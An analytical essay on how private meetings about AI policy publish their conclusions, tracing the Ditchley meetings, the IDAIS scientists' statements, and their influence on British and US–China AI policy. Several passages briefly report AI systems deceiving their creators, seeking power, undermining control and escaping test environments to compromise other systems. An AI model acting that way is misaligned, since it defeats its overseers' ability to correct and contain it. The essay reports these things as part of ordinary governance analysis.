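Conference houses have no duty to publish anything, so it is fair to compare their notes with the silence that follows most private meetings. Bilderberg Meetings, which runs an annual private conference, lists its topics each year. The 2024 list begins with "State of AI" and "AI Safety", which reveals little about what was said. Ditchley's February 2023 note contains eight pages of argument and the name of everyone who came. The note was not especially flattering to the guests, since many of them were building or funding a technology that they feared losing control of.

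Ditchley also does not regard publication as its main purpose. In a conversation transcribed on SayIt (2022), an online archive, a speaker apparently from Ditchley (the transcript seems to render the name as "digitally") said that "we don't focus too much on writing papers around policy". The speaker said the aim was for guests to improve their own thinking and take it back to their work. On this view, the guests matter most, and a fuller note would be of little use to them because they were at the meeting.

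Defenders can add that readers can judge whether a proposal, such as auditing AI at three levels, would work without knowing who made it. Naming the speaker would add little and might discourage the next guest from speaking freely.

I think this is right about arguments, but much of what the notes contain is testimony, and its value depends on who gives it. Examples include a forecast of artificial general intelligence, a company's estimate of what a new model costs, and a claim that nobody in the industry will slow down. The February 2024 summary reports that 60 per cent of some large area of work would have incorporated AI by 2025, and that the next version of ChatGPT was "said to cost $2.5bn". It gives no source for either figure, so readers can do very little with them.

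Unfortunately, Ditchley has published least about what officials and technology companies tell each other about national security, which outsiders have few other ways to learn. Intelligence officials may have agreed to attend only on condition of secrecy. That would be a good reason to withhold their names, but a weaker one for withholding six or eight pages of anonymous argument.

The premise therefore holds reasonably well for what guests discussed in February 2023 and at Wilton Park's two meetings in the spring of 2026, but it fails for Ditchley's 2025 conference. The notes almost always give the public too little information about what sort of person held each view.

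Wilton Park's childhood report is a partial exception. Dunn wrote that young people expressed distrust of the systems meant to protect them, whereas technology companies were more positive about what AI could do. This tells readers how the groups differed without identifying anyone. But the report attributes the call for binding and urgent regulation to "some participants" and then includes "Implement binding and urgent regulation on AI" in its list of suggestions without that qualification.

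Several improvements would cost the houses almost nothing:

- Keep the full note on the meeting's main web page, next to the short summary.
- State whether a full note will follow, and give the reason if it will not.
- Send guests a draft to correct, and state in the published version that they saw it.
- Name any AI tool that helped with the report and the sections it drafted.
- Give job roles where names are too sensitive. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) name senior people but list others only by role, such as "AI Senior Scientist".

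The most valuable change would be to report how opinion divided by sector, because a minister would learn far more from that than from "some argued". Before the last session, the host could hold an anonymous paper vote on three or four of the disputed questions, with a box for the voter's sector. This would take perhaps ten minutes. The note could then report, to invent an example, that 15 of the 41 guests thought artificial general intelligence might arrive within three years, including 7 of the 11 from technology companies.

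The host would need to take care that the results did not reveal how individuals voted. Ditchley's February 2023 meeting had only two journalists, so separate figures for the press would nearly identify them. Unanimous votes in larger groups pose the same problem. If all seven guests from government favoured a slowdown, anyone with the guest list would know how each of them had voted. Combining the small groups and writing "most" instead of "all" would prevent this in nearly every case.

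## When participants sign a public statement: the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Ditchley's notes report what "some argued" without naming them. A signed statement shows who supports the text, but almost nothing about what the signatories disagreed on before they settled it. In October 2023, for example, scientists from China and Western countries met at Ditchley Park for three days and then published a statement under their own names. The series they started, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), has since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

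### How a signed statement differs from a note

A director can write a note alone after the meeting and include ideas that most of the guests rejected. Signatories to a public statement have to accept the whole text, so anyone whose name the group wants can press for a change. The final text therefore tends to keep only the claims that everyone can accept. The Ditchley signatories, for instance, wanted compulsory registration of AI models "above a certain capability threshold" but gave no figure. They may have been happy to leave the number to regulators, or they may have failed to agree on one.

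A list of signatories can also leave out people who attended. IDAIS names Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent guest at the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, and his laboratory was a partner in the event. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories, and he is not among them. He may have objected to something, or he may not sign public statements.

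The participants publish their statements in English and Chinese, and the two versions do not always match. In the English text from Ditchley, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity", where the Chinese text uses a word closer to "will". The English text of the April 2026 London statement describes "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These differences are probably slips, but knowing exactly what a signatory in Beijing endorsed requires checking both versions.

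Publishing a joint text does not break a rule against naming speakers, because it discloses a shared conclusion without revealing who said what. Guest and colleagues, whose advice to organisers came out on the same day as the Ditchley statement, recommend both confidentiality and a published account. They see a particular benefit when participants come from rival countries. American and Chinese developers might each neglect safety because they assume the other side will. A joint statement can make it harder to believe that the other side's experts are unconcerned, even if no government adopts any of its recommendations.

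### The first dialogue, at Ditchley

Four scientists convened the meeting of 18–20 October 2023. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell was a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

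FAR AI, a non-profit research organisation, organised and facilitated the event, according to its own *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*. Its partners were the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley.

Nineteen people signed the statement. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the text and their names. Four worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. Most of the others were researchers in North America and Britain. One signatory had run the British government's Office for AI.

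Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed. The demands on developers therefore came almost entirely from people who would not have to meet them, although HongJiang Zhang's academy trains large models.

The signatories thought that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and that users could easily bypass the safety filters of the time. They saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control altogether. They also warned that even systems that did what their designers intended could weaken or displace existing institutions.

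### The Ditchley statement and the Bletchley Declaration

One aim of the dialogue was to "inform intergovernmental processes", and the first AI summit was less than two weeks away. On its opening day, 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The table compares the scientists' nine main demands with the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

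| What the scientists wanted | What governments agreed at Bletchley |
|---|---|
| An international coordination process for advanced AI | A weaker version: further summits and a global dialogue, using existing forums |
| Compulsory registration of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies | Nothing |
| Government monitoring of large data centres and tracking of AI incidents | Nothing |
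| Independent audits of frontier developers' security and model safety | No independent audits, only a "particularly strong responsibility" on developers, including for testing |
| A duty on developers to give the authorities risk assessments and risk policies | A weaker version: encouragement of "context-appropriate transparency" |
| Red lines that, if crossed, require the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies | Nothing |
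| Proof to regulators, during training and before release, that a system will not cross the red lines | Nothing |
| A global network of AI safety research and governance institutions | A close match: a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety, without the governance institutions |
| A third of developers' AI research spending for safety, and public funding in at least the same proportion | Nothing |

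Three of the nine demands have a counterpart in the Declaration, which omits nearly everything that would have forced a company to act. The two texts are more similar in how they describe the danger, since both cover deliberate misuse and loss of control. Governments accepted the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not call the risk existential.

The published statement very probably did not affect even the three matches, because the scientists released it on 31 October, the day before the Declaration, which left 28 countries too little time to redraft an agreed text. Participants could have passed their conclusions to officials privately after the dialogue ended on 20 October, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

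Many of the demands were already in circulation. Guest and colleagues describe a plan to license the largest training runs, test models before release and track clusters of computing power. They drew it from two earlier papers by leading figures in AI governance. Fynn Heide, one of Guest's co-authors, also worked on the dialogue and signed its statement, so the overlap is not surprising. Compulsory disclosure and audits had both come up at Ditchley in February 2023. If governments had adopted these ideas at Bletchley, the October dialogue would have been only one of several possible sources.

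The research network is the closest match, but it too has another likely origin. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) describes the network as building on the prime minister's announcement, a week earlier, of a British AI Safety Institute.

On the second day of the summit, governments and companies took up testing in a separate text that came closer to the demand for audits. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China is not listed, although Chinese scientists had joined the call for independent checks on AI developers.

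The dialogue may have had more influence through the people who attended it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) records that Britain commissioned Bengio on 2 November to lead an international report on the state of AI science. But Bengio was one of the best-known AI scientists in the world, so the government probably did not need the dialogue to find him. According to a Financial Times report quoted by MR Online, some Chinese delegates also went to Bletchley having endorsed a statement that took existential risk more seriously than the Declaration did. The newspaper listed an "international regulatory body" among their demands, which went further than the coordination process in the Ditchley text.

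Ministers who wanted to defend the government's invitation to China could also point to the joint statement as evidence that Chinese scientists shared their concerns. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, had urged the government to reconsider the invitation, as Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) describes. Ministers had decided to invite China without the statement's help, though, and it is unclear whether any of them used it.

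### Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London

Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped to develop the first dialogue, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which took over the series. The forum began as a project under FAR AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. It takes no money from companies that develop AI.

| Meeting | Main new demand | Signatories |
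|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | A ban on developing AI that crosses specific red lines | At least 24, including the chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, and ways to verify safety claims | More than 30, including an Anthropic researcher and a former president of Ireland |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Red lines that outsiders can verify, and AI that is safe by design | 32, including two staff of an institute under China's industry ministry |
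| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Legally binding triggers for testing and delaying models with dangerous cyber capabilities | The participants; Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang all attended |

At Ditchley the scientists had asked for red lines without saying what they should be. In Beijing they said that nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The next day they presented these red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. According to IDAIS, which organised the meeting, the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

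The Venice statement is the most detailed about institutions. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces its recommendations in full. States would set up an international body to ensure that each adopted a minimum set of precautions, and could eventually make market access depend on compliance. Developers would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system has a low probability of causing harm, as engineers do in other dangerous industries. These stricter requirements would apply once a model passed an early-warning threshold, a level of ability that suggests it is approaching a red line.

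The signatories also changed their funding demand. At Ditchley they wanted each leading developer to spend a third of its AI research budget on safety, but in Venice they wanted independent global funds that would eventually equal a third of all AI research and development spending. No single company can meet the Venice target, so it is harder to say who is responsible if it is missed.

At the Shanghai meeting, participants cited cases of AI systems undermining their creators' attempts to control them, a kind of evidence that had been scarce in 2023. They asked governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring before and after release.

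At the Royal Society in London, the subject shifted from AI systems escaping human control to people misusing them. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text of the statement. The signatories predicted that within a year, people outside government with "minimal capacity" would gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds for testing and delaying models, and to write them into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also wanted compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from building a dangerous pathogen with AI's help.

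This is a prediction that outsiders can check in April 2027, unlike the anonymous forecasts in Ditchley's note of February 2023.

None of the later meetings took place at Ditchley. The foundation had contributed a secluded venue and its name as a partner, which may have mattered more at the first meeting, when the series had no record of its own. The scientists then negotiated longer and more specific statements in a Beijing hotel and a Venetian house, which suggests that Ditchley was not essential to reaching agreement. Gathering in Beijing also allowed them to meet senior Chinese officials the next day, which would have been harder to arrange in Oxfordshire.

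### The London statement and the US–China agreement

In September 2026, five months after the London meeting, the presidents of the United States and China met in Washington. Their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with an exchange planned for November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the ChinaTechNews staff, quotes both official texts. The American text uses President Trump's preferred name for AI, "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI".

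The dialogue and incident channel are modest steps toward what the London signatories wanted. They had said that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, and that arrangements between leading AI countries to share information about threats were essential. However, the published terms include no testing thresholds, release delays or controls on access to the most dangerous models. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs.

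China's own account of the talks comes closer still. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in this account, Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The English version of the London statement asks states to "commit to prevention efforts", but the Chinese version asks them to work *together* to prevent the threats, which is close to what Xi said. China could have taken this language from the statement, but it is more likely to be ordinary diplomatic language, since governments promise to work together on almost everything.

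The demand for a legal compact has had less success. In the same month as the summit, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House on voluntary safety measures that has no formal means of enforcement, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The London signatories had described this kind of arrangement as insufficient.

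Washington and Beijing also had plenty of other reasons to act. AI models had broken out of test environments and compromised other organisations' systems, and prominent people had spent weeks calling for stricter rules. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), published in October with 420 signatories, asked for an international body to standardise ways of containing such models and to record failures. Scientists can evidently make a joint demand of this kind without a three-day residential meeting. The dialogues offer something narrower, a text that Chinese and Western participants have negotiated with each other and can then take to officials in person.

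Campaigners have taken up the red lines more than the other proposals. In September 2025 supporters launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly. A year later AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) cited that call in urging governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The Beijing scientists had named autonomous self-improvement as a red line in March 2024, so they may have influenced the later campaigns.

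Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before the United Nations' 2026 dialogue on AI, governments as a group ranked building countries' capacity to use and govern AI first, while most other groups ranked safety first. An international body to enforce red lines would need the support of many governments that do not yet see safety as the most urgent problem.

### The Pugwash precedent

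The Beijing signatories compared their task to the Cold War cooperation between scientists and governments, which they said "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". They were probably thinking of the Pugwash Conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from both sides to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons, and about thirty of them met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, two years later.

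Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, and Gardels credits its conferences with influencing treaties that limited nuclear tests, missile defences and the spread of nuclear weapons, and agreements against chemical and biological weapons. But he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice dialogue, so he has some interest in comparing the dialogues to Pugwash. He also places the first dialogue at Bletchley Park, where the summit was held, instead of at Ditchley. The mistake is surely innocent, but it makes the scientists look closer to the governments' decisions than they were.

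Kraft and Sachse, historians whom Guest and colleagues cite, are more cautious. They found that Pugwash scientists never really set aside their national loyalties, though they liked to say they could. The idea that they could was still somewhat useful, because it helped create a community whose members stayed committed through the most hostile periods. Other research that Guest and colleagues cite suggests that international networks of experts helped states cooperate on nuclear arms control. On this account, influence passed through people who knew one another and whose own governments listened to them.

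Guest and colleagues expect AI dialogues to work similarly, mostly through participants' private conversations with their own institutions. If so, comparing published texts will miss much of the dialogues' influence, and the signatures of well-connected people will matter more than a long list of names.

Pugwash had serious problems too. Visa difficulties kept some scientists away. Many Americans saw Cyrus Eaton, a major funder, as sympathetic to communism, which hurt the conferences' credibility. President Johnson's administration avoided them for fear of political attack. The Safe AI Forum refuses money from AI developers, which guards against a similar suspicion about companies, but Western scientists can still be accused of helping a rival country.

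The comparison with Pugwash is weakest on who controls the technology. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so a government that accepted its scientists' advice could act on it directly. Companies build most of the leading AI models, so a government that agrees to a red line must make those companies respect it. The Venice statement would have each state regulate its own developers, but a state may be reluctant to do so if it thinks its companies are in a race.

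The signatories only partly fill this gap. Chinese companies have sent senior people, including the chief executive of Zhipu AI. Sam Bowman, a member of Anthropic's technical staff who signed in Venice and Shanghai, is the only employee of a leading American developer on the first four lists. No executive of OpenAI, Google or Meta has signed any of those four statements.

Guest and colleagues also discuss the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, which may be a better precedent for a published statement. The US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad adopted recommendations from the conference's summary. A public funder can attach safety conditions to biologists' grants. Such conditions would work for university AI researchers, but hardly for a company that raises billions from investors.

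Another objection is that Chinese participants are closer to their government than Western participants are to theirs, so their signatures may reflect official policy more than scientific judgement. Guest and colleagues accept that the Chinese government probably has more political influence over universities and companies than the American government does, and they describe the Beijing Academy of AI as quasi-governmental. This may limit what Chinese participants can say and affect how others interpret it. The signatories in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai also included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

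The reply is that Pugwash had the same imbalance, with Soviet scientists closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs, and the conferences were still useful. Such ties also give a dialogue a way to reach decision-makers. Hi-Network's *Western and Chinese researchers identify red lines to prevent AI existential risks* describes the attendance of Chinese officials at the Beijing meeting as a sign of tacit government support.

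The reply is persuasive as a reason to invite Chinese participants, but a reader still cannot tell whether a scientist signed out of conviction or because the government found the text convenient. Even so, for anyone who wants the two governments to cooperate, a signature that Beijing permitted may be more useful than one from a dissenter with no influence there.

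## What counts as influence, tested on British AI policy in 2023

The fourth premise in the case for these meetings is that their ideas reach the people who decide. Ditchley's February 2023 conference is the best place to look for proof. Within nine months Britain had set up an AI taskforce, hosted the first AI summit and founded an AI safety institute. Several of the people involved had been at Ditchley:

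- Matt Clifford, an investor who chaired ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, advised on the taskforce and then represented the prime minister in preparing the summit.
- Ian Hogarth, also an investor, chaired the taskforce and later the institute.
- Nitarshan Rajkumar, whom Ditchley listed as a doctoral student, worked on the institute and the summit as a civil servant.
- Jack Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that promised the government early access to their models.
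- Dame Angela McLean was the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and Blake Bower was a director at DSIT, the technology department.

Ditchley tries to invite people who are likely to be influential, so some of them should hold important jobs later even if the conference changes nothing. This list therefore doesn't show that the conference helped to produce the policy.

### Five meanings of influence

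People who call a meeting influential may be making any of five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| People who later made the decisions attended | A guest list and a record of their later posts |
| Guests made new contacts | Letters or testimony showing that they first met there and stayed in touch |
| A later document took up the meeting's ideas or wording | A distinctive idea in both texts, with no earlier source |
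| The meeting won a subject a place on an agenda | Drafts of the agenda from before and after, or an account from whoever planned it |
| The meeting changed a decision | Evidence of what the deciders had intended and why they changed their minds |

Only the last of these is counterfactual influence, a difference that would not have happened without the meeting. Most people want to know about this kind of influence, and the easiest mistake is to prove that somebody attended and then write as if the meeting had changed their decision.

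A meeting can also change a decision without leaving any of the other traces. An official might arrive at Ditchley planning to build a national chatbot and leave convinced that the government should test other people's models instead. The official's later advice might not repeat a single phrase from the conference. Comparing texts would miss this change, and it would also miss a bad proposal that somebody quietly dropped after a conversation at dinner.

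### How process tracing works

Nobody can observe what British AI policy would have been in 2023 without the Ditchley conference. For single cases like this, political scientists use process tracing. They write out the rival causal explanations in some detail, work out what documents and testimony should exist if each were true, and then look for them.

Some of these tests can only rule an explanation out. If Hogarth had gone to Ditchley after his appointment, the conference could not have led to it. He went four months before, so the conference could have led to it, but the timing doesn't rule out any other explanation. Researchers call this a hoop test because an explanation must pass through the hoop to remain possible.

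Other tests can come close to settling the matter. An official's note recommending Hogarth because of what he said at Ditchley would be a "smoking gun". Failing to find such a note proves much less, since most conversations that affect a decision are never recorded.

Roughly the right kind of records exist for more official channels. The AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the government, met on 26 April 2023, and its minutes (AI Council, 2023) list who attended and what they discussed. Bower attended, two months after the Ditchley meeting. The head of the new taskforce told members about its development and its first £100 million, and they offered their support. The minutes let a historian show what officials told the council and when, whereas the public record of the Ditchley meeting consists of a guest list and the director's impressions.

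An example with invented numbers shows why the type of evidence matters so much. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the conference changed British AI policy. If it did, there is a 95 per cent chance that the key people attended, but given how Ditchley chooses its guests, there is a 70 per cent chance that they attended even if it didn't.

In 1,000 hypothetical cases of this kind, the meeting changes policy in 200, and the key people attend in 190 of those. They also attend in 560 of the 800 cases where the meeting changes nothing. They therefore attend in 750 cases, and the meeting changes policy in 190 of these, or about 25 per cent. Knowing that they attended raises the estimated chance that the meeting changed policy by only about five points, from 20 per cent.

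| Evidence (all numbers invented) | Probability if the meeting changed policy | Probability if it did not | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key people attended | 95% | 70% | About 25% |
| An official minute credits the meeting | 20% | 1% | About 83% |
| No such minute exists | 80% | 99% | About 17% |

The minute is strong evidence of influence because officials would hardly ever write one if the meeting had made no difference. They would seldom write one even if it had made a difference. That doesn't weaken the evidence much when a minute exists, but it means the lack of one lowers the estimate only slightly.

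Clifford, Hogarth and Rajkumar are not three separate pieces of evidence for the conference's influence, because Ditchley's skill at spotting people in this field could explain all three.

### From taskforce to institute

Ministers first announced the taskforce in mid-March 2023 in the *Integrated Review Refresh 2023*, a UK government review of foreign and security policy. They promised to bring government and industry together to build "UK sovereign capability in foundation models". Foundation models are large, general models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and "sovereign" here means under national control.

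The announcement came about three weeks after the Ditchley conference, and the drafting dates leave a little room for the conference to have had an effect. The review's paragraph on the taskforce mentions Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, which Google announced on 6 February, so officials must have written or revised the paragraph after that. The review also gives figures correct as of 1 March, so officials were still editing it after the conference. But a government does not usually invent a new body and clear it with the prime minister in a few days, so the idea had probably been around for longer.

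The following months brought money, a summit and a permanent institution.

| Date in 2023 | Decision | Stated purpose at the time | Ditchley guests with a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | Taskforce announced | National capability and advice to ministers | Clifford, reported as its chair |
| 24 April | First £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce | National capability, better public services, safe and reliable AI | Clifford, as adviser |
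| 7 June | Summit announced | International action on AI safety | Clifford, as the prime minister's representative |
| 18 June | Hogarth appointed chair | Safety research before the summit | Hogarth |
| 2 November | Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute | Testing new models before and after release | Hogarth, still as chair, and Rajkumar |

The taskforce's purpose changed a great deal. In April, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money was for computing infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers wanted Britain to set a global standard for AI safety, but they put at least as much weight on productivity and growth. Safety research had become a key focus by June, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

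This sequence counts against the view that Ditchley turned the government towards safety. Guests in February had talked repeatedly about AI running out of control. If that had made a deep impression on the officials present, it should show in the plans of March and April, but those plans were mainly about keeping Britain from falling behind. The officials may have come home worried and had to wait for ministers to share their concern, but then something else must have persuaded the ministers.

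A visit to Downing Street in May 2023 by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic is a good candidate for influence. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes how they came to discuss the economic opportunities of AI, and how Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, surprised them by asking about the risks. He invited them to the summit and got each of them to promise the government access to new models before release.

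Officials then had to find out what they had been promised. They asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let anyone who has them run a copy. The companies refused, and officials later conceded privately that asking had been a mistake. The government's testers eventually used the models on the companies' own computers, and the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests. The institute's basic way of working therefore came out of bargaining after the May visit, and the companies had most of the leverage in that bargaining.

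By September ministers had given the taskforce an advisory board, whose members included Yoshua Bengio and the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Clifford became the board's vice-chair to connect the taskforce's work with the summit, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023). On 2 November the taskforce became permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Its job, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to test AI for risks ranging from bias to the loss of human control.

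### What else could explain it

The best rival explanation for the taskforce is that official advisers had already asked for something very like it. In December 2022 the AI Council drafted a memo, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity*, urging the government to build "national and sovereign capability" in large language models and to work with industry and academia on the options, the risks of doing nothing and a plan of action. According to ML@CL's *AI Council*, a page by the Cambridge research group that contributed to the work, this advice went to the science minister as a letter that month, two months before the Ditchley meeting.

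The memo badly weakens the argument from wording. The director's note on the February conference raises the idea of "sovereign" language models, and the March announcement promised sovereign capability. Given the memo, the simplest explanation is that the conference and the government were both drawing on a discussion that had started earlier. The shared wording would otherwise look like a promising case of uptake.

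Clifford was probably close to that discussion too. He chaired ARIA, and the council's memo mentions a roundtable with ARIA planned for January 2023. The memo does not show that he attended, but his agency was involved in the discussion before he went to Ditchley.

Other people were pushing in the same direction. In February 2023 Adrian Joseph, an executive at the telecoms company BT and a member of the AI Council, told MPs that Britain should invest in its own large language models. Tech Monitor quoted him in its March report on the taskforce, together with Michael Wooldridge of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Wooldridge, who had been a guest at Ditchley only weeks before, welcomed the taskforce as a first step towards a capability that his institute had advocated for the past year. He had an obvious reason to mention the institute's lobbying,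 but his remark fits the view that the idea was well established by the time of the conference.

The council's memo does not prove that the council caused the taskforce, either. *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), a longer briefing that the AI Council's members published in April, recalls their December advice and welcomes the taskforce but does not take credit for it. The members have a better claim to influence than Ditchley because they gave the right minister specific written advice, and gave it first. A note from the minister's office on why the government acted would be stronger evidence.

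ChatGPT explains much of the urgency. Ministers cited it when they announced the taskforce, and OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 in the same week. But governments everywhere knew about ChatGPT and most did not set up a testing institute that year, so it explains why Britain acted in 2023 better than why Britain chose to set up an institute.

Public argument better explains the turn towards safety. In late March the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter, signed by thousands of people, calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In April Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". At the end of May the heads of the leading companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

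TIME reports that Sunak asked the visiting executives why they had signed this last statement, but the Center for AI Safety published it about a week after the visit. The executives may have signed it before publication, or TIME's two sources may have combined two conversations into one. Memory of the order of events is unreliable even after a year or two, which is a good reason to prefer documents from the time.

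Ditchley could have shaped Hogarth's essay, but he clearly knew the subject already. The essay came out about seven weeks after the conference, where he had spent two days discussing its subject. However, he had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He had also been an early backer of Anthropic, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). When he became chair, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models.

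Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic, so he had very likely dealt with its founders before he and Clark were at Ditchley together. Their attendance is therefore weak evidence that the meeting gave the future chair of the taskforce a new contact at an AI company.

The same goes for others on the list. A separate TIME article describes Clifford as being on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI companies and as having helped design the taskforce in spring 2023. When Rajkumar left government in August 2024, he wrote that he had spent two years creating the institute, the summit and a national computing resource for AI research (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). If the two years are exact, he was already in government about six months before the conference, though Ditchley listed him only as a student. He may have been both, or "two years" may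 be a round number.

These people belonged to a small circle of investors, researchers and officials who also met elsewhere. Belonging to that circle would get someone invited to Ditchley and make them a natural choice for a government job, so neither the invitation nor the job need have led to the other. This explains the guest list at least as well as the claim that Ditchley changed policy does, and we already know the circle existed.

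The Ditchley conference could still have had a smaller effect. Officials such as Bower, or Kata Escott, who ran the Cabinet Office's science and technology strategy team, had two days to see how Hogarth argued and whether other people trusted him. If one of them later put his name forward, the conference contributed to his appointment as the taskforce's chair, even though it had nothing to do with creating the taskforce. I think this is the most plausible route to real influence, and much more plausible than the idea that Ditchley invented the policy, but it is speculation. The government said it chose Hogarth for his experience as an entrepreneur, his work on the annual report and his connections across the industry, none of which he acquired at Ditchley.

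### Who credits the meeting

Ditchley's own claim is surprisingly modest. Its trustees signed their 2022–23 annual report on 28 July 2023, after the government had announced the £100 million and the summit and appointed Hogarth. They wrote that the conference had put the Ditchley Foundation "at the centre of the urgent debate" on this form of AI. They did not connect the conference with the taskforce or the summit, or mention that Hogarth, one of their guests, was now running the taskforce.

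The trustees did mention such a connection elsewhere in the same report, which describes how General Christopher Cavoli came to a Ditchley conference on Russia in June 2022 to think through the problems he would soon face as NATO's commander in Europe. They could have written a similar sentence about Hogarth without breaking the Ditchley Rule, since his name was already on a published guest list. That they didn't is modest evidence against a large effect, because a charity that depends partly on donors has good reason to mention its successes.

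A year later the Ditchley Foundation said it had been "ahead of the curve" on AI, but again claimed no credit for the taskforce, the summit or the institute. It relies on guests to have an effect through their own work, and warns that the benefits are often hard to measure in the short term. The foundation could therefore be right about its influence and still have almost no evidence of it.

No public account by a guest or a journalist appears to credit the February conference either. TIME's long article on the institute's origins does not mention Ditchley. When Rajkumar left, Clifford and Hogarth praised his work, and Clifford wrote of Britain's progress "over the last 18 months". Eighteen months before August 2024 was February 2023, the month of the conference. But ChatGPT was also becoming a political issue around then, and people rarely use a figure like "18 months" to refer to a specific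 event.

A week after the summit, Clifford told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023) that the prime minister had decided to hold it because AI systems were already surprising their makers and companies would release far more expensive ones in 2024. He placed the decision "in the summer", several months after Ditchley. He also said he had done some track 2 work involving China during the preparations, so unofficial talks played some part, though he did not describe them in that answer.

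The Ditchley Rule helps explain some of this silence. A guest could say "that conference changed my mind", but not that Jack Clark changed it. More informative testimony is more likely to break the rule, so government files are a better place to look. Several officials attended, and somebody could ask DSIT and the Cabinet Office under the Freedom of Information Act for any notes those officials wrote afterwards and for the papers on choosing a chair. The request would cost almost nothing, though it might be refused.

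### The official events before the summit

The government acknowledged some meetings as preparation for Bletchley. In his summary of the summit, the chair named the Royal Society, the trade association techUK, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute as hosts of earlier discussions, but not Ditchley. He introduced the names with "including", so the list may not be complete, and nobody would expect it to cover a conference held before the government had announced a summit.

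The omission matters more for the scientists' dialogue at Ditchley in October 2023, which the foundation later described as preparation for the summit. The most likely reason is that the dialogue, unlike the four events, was not official. DSIT and the British Academy, for example, intended the outcomes of their roundtable to inform planning for the summit directly.

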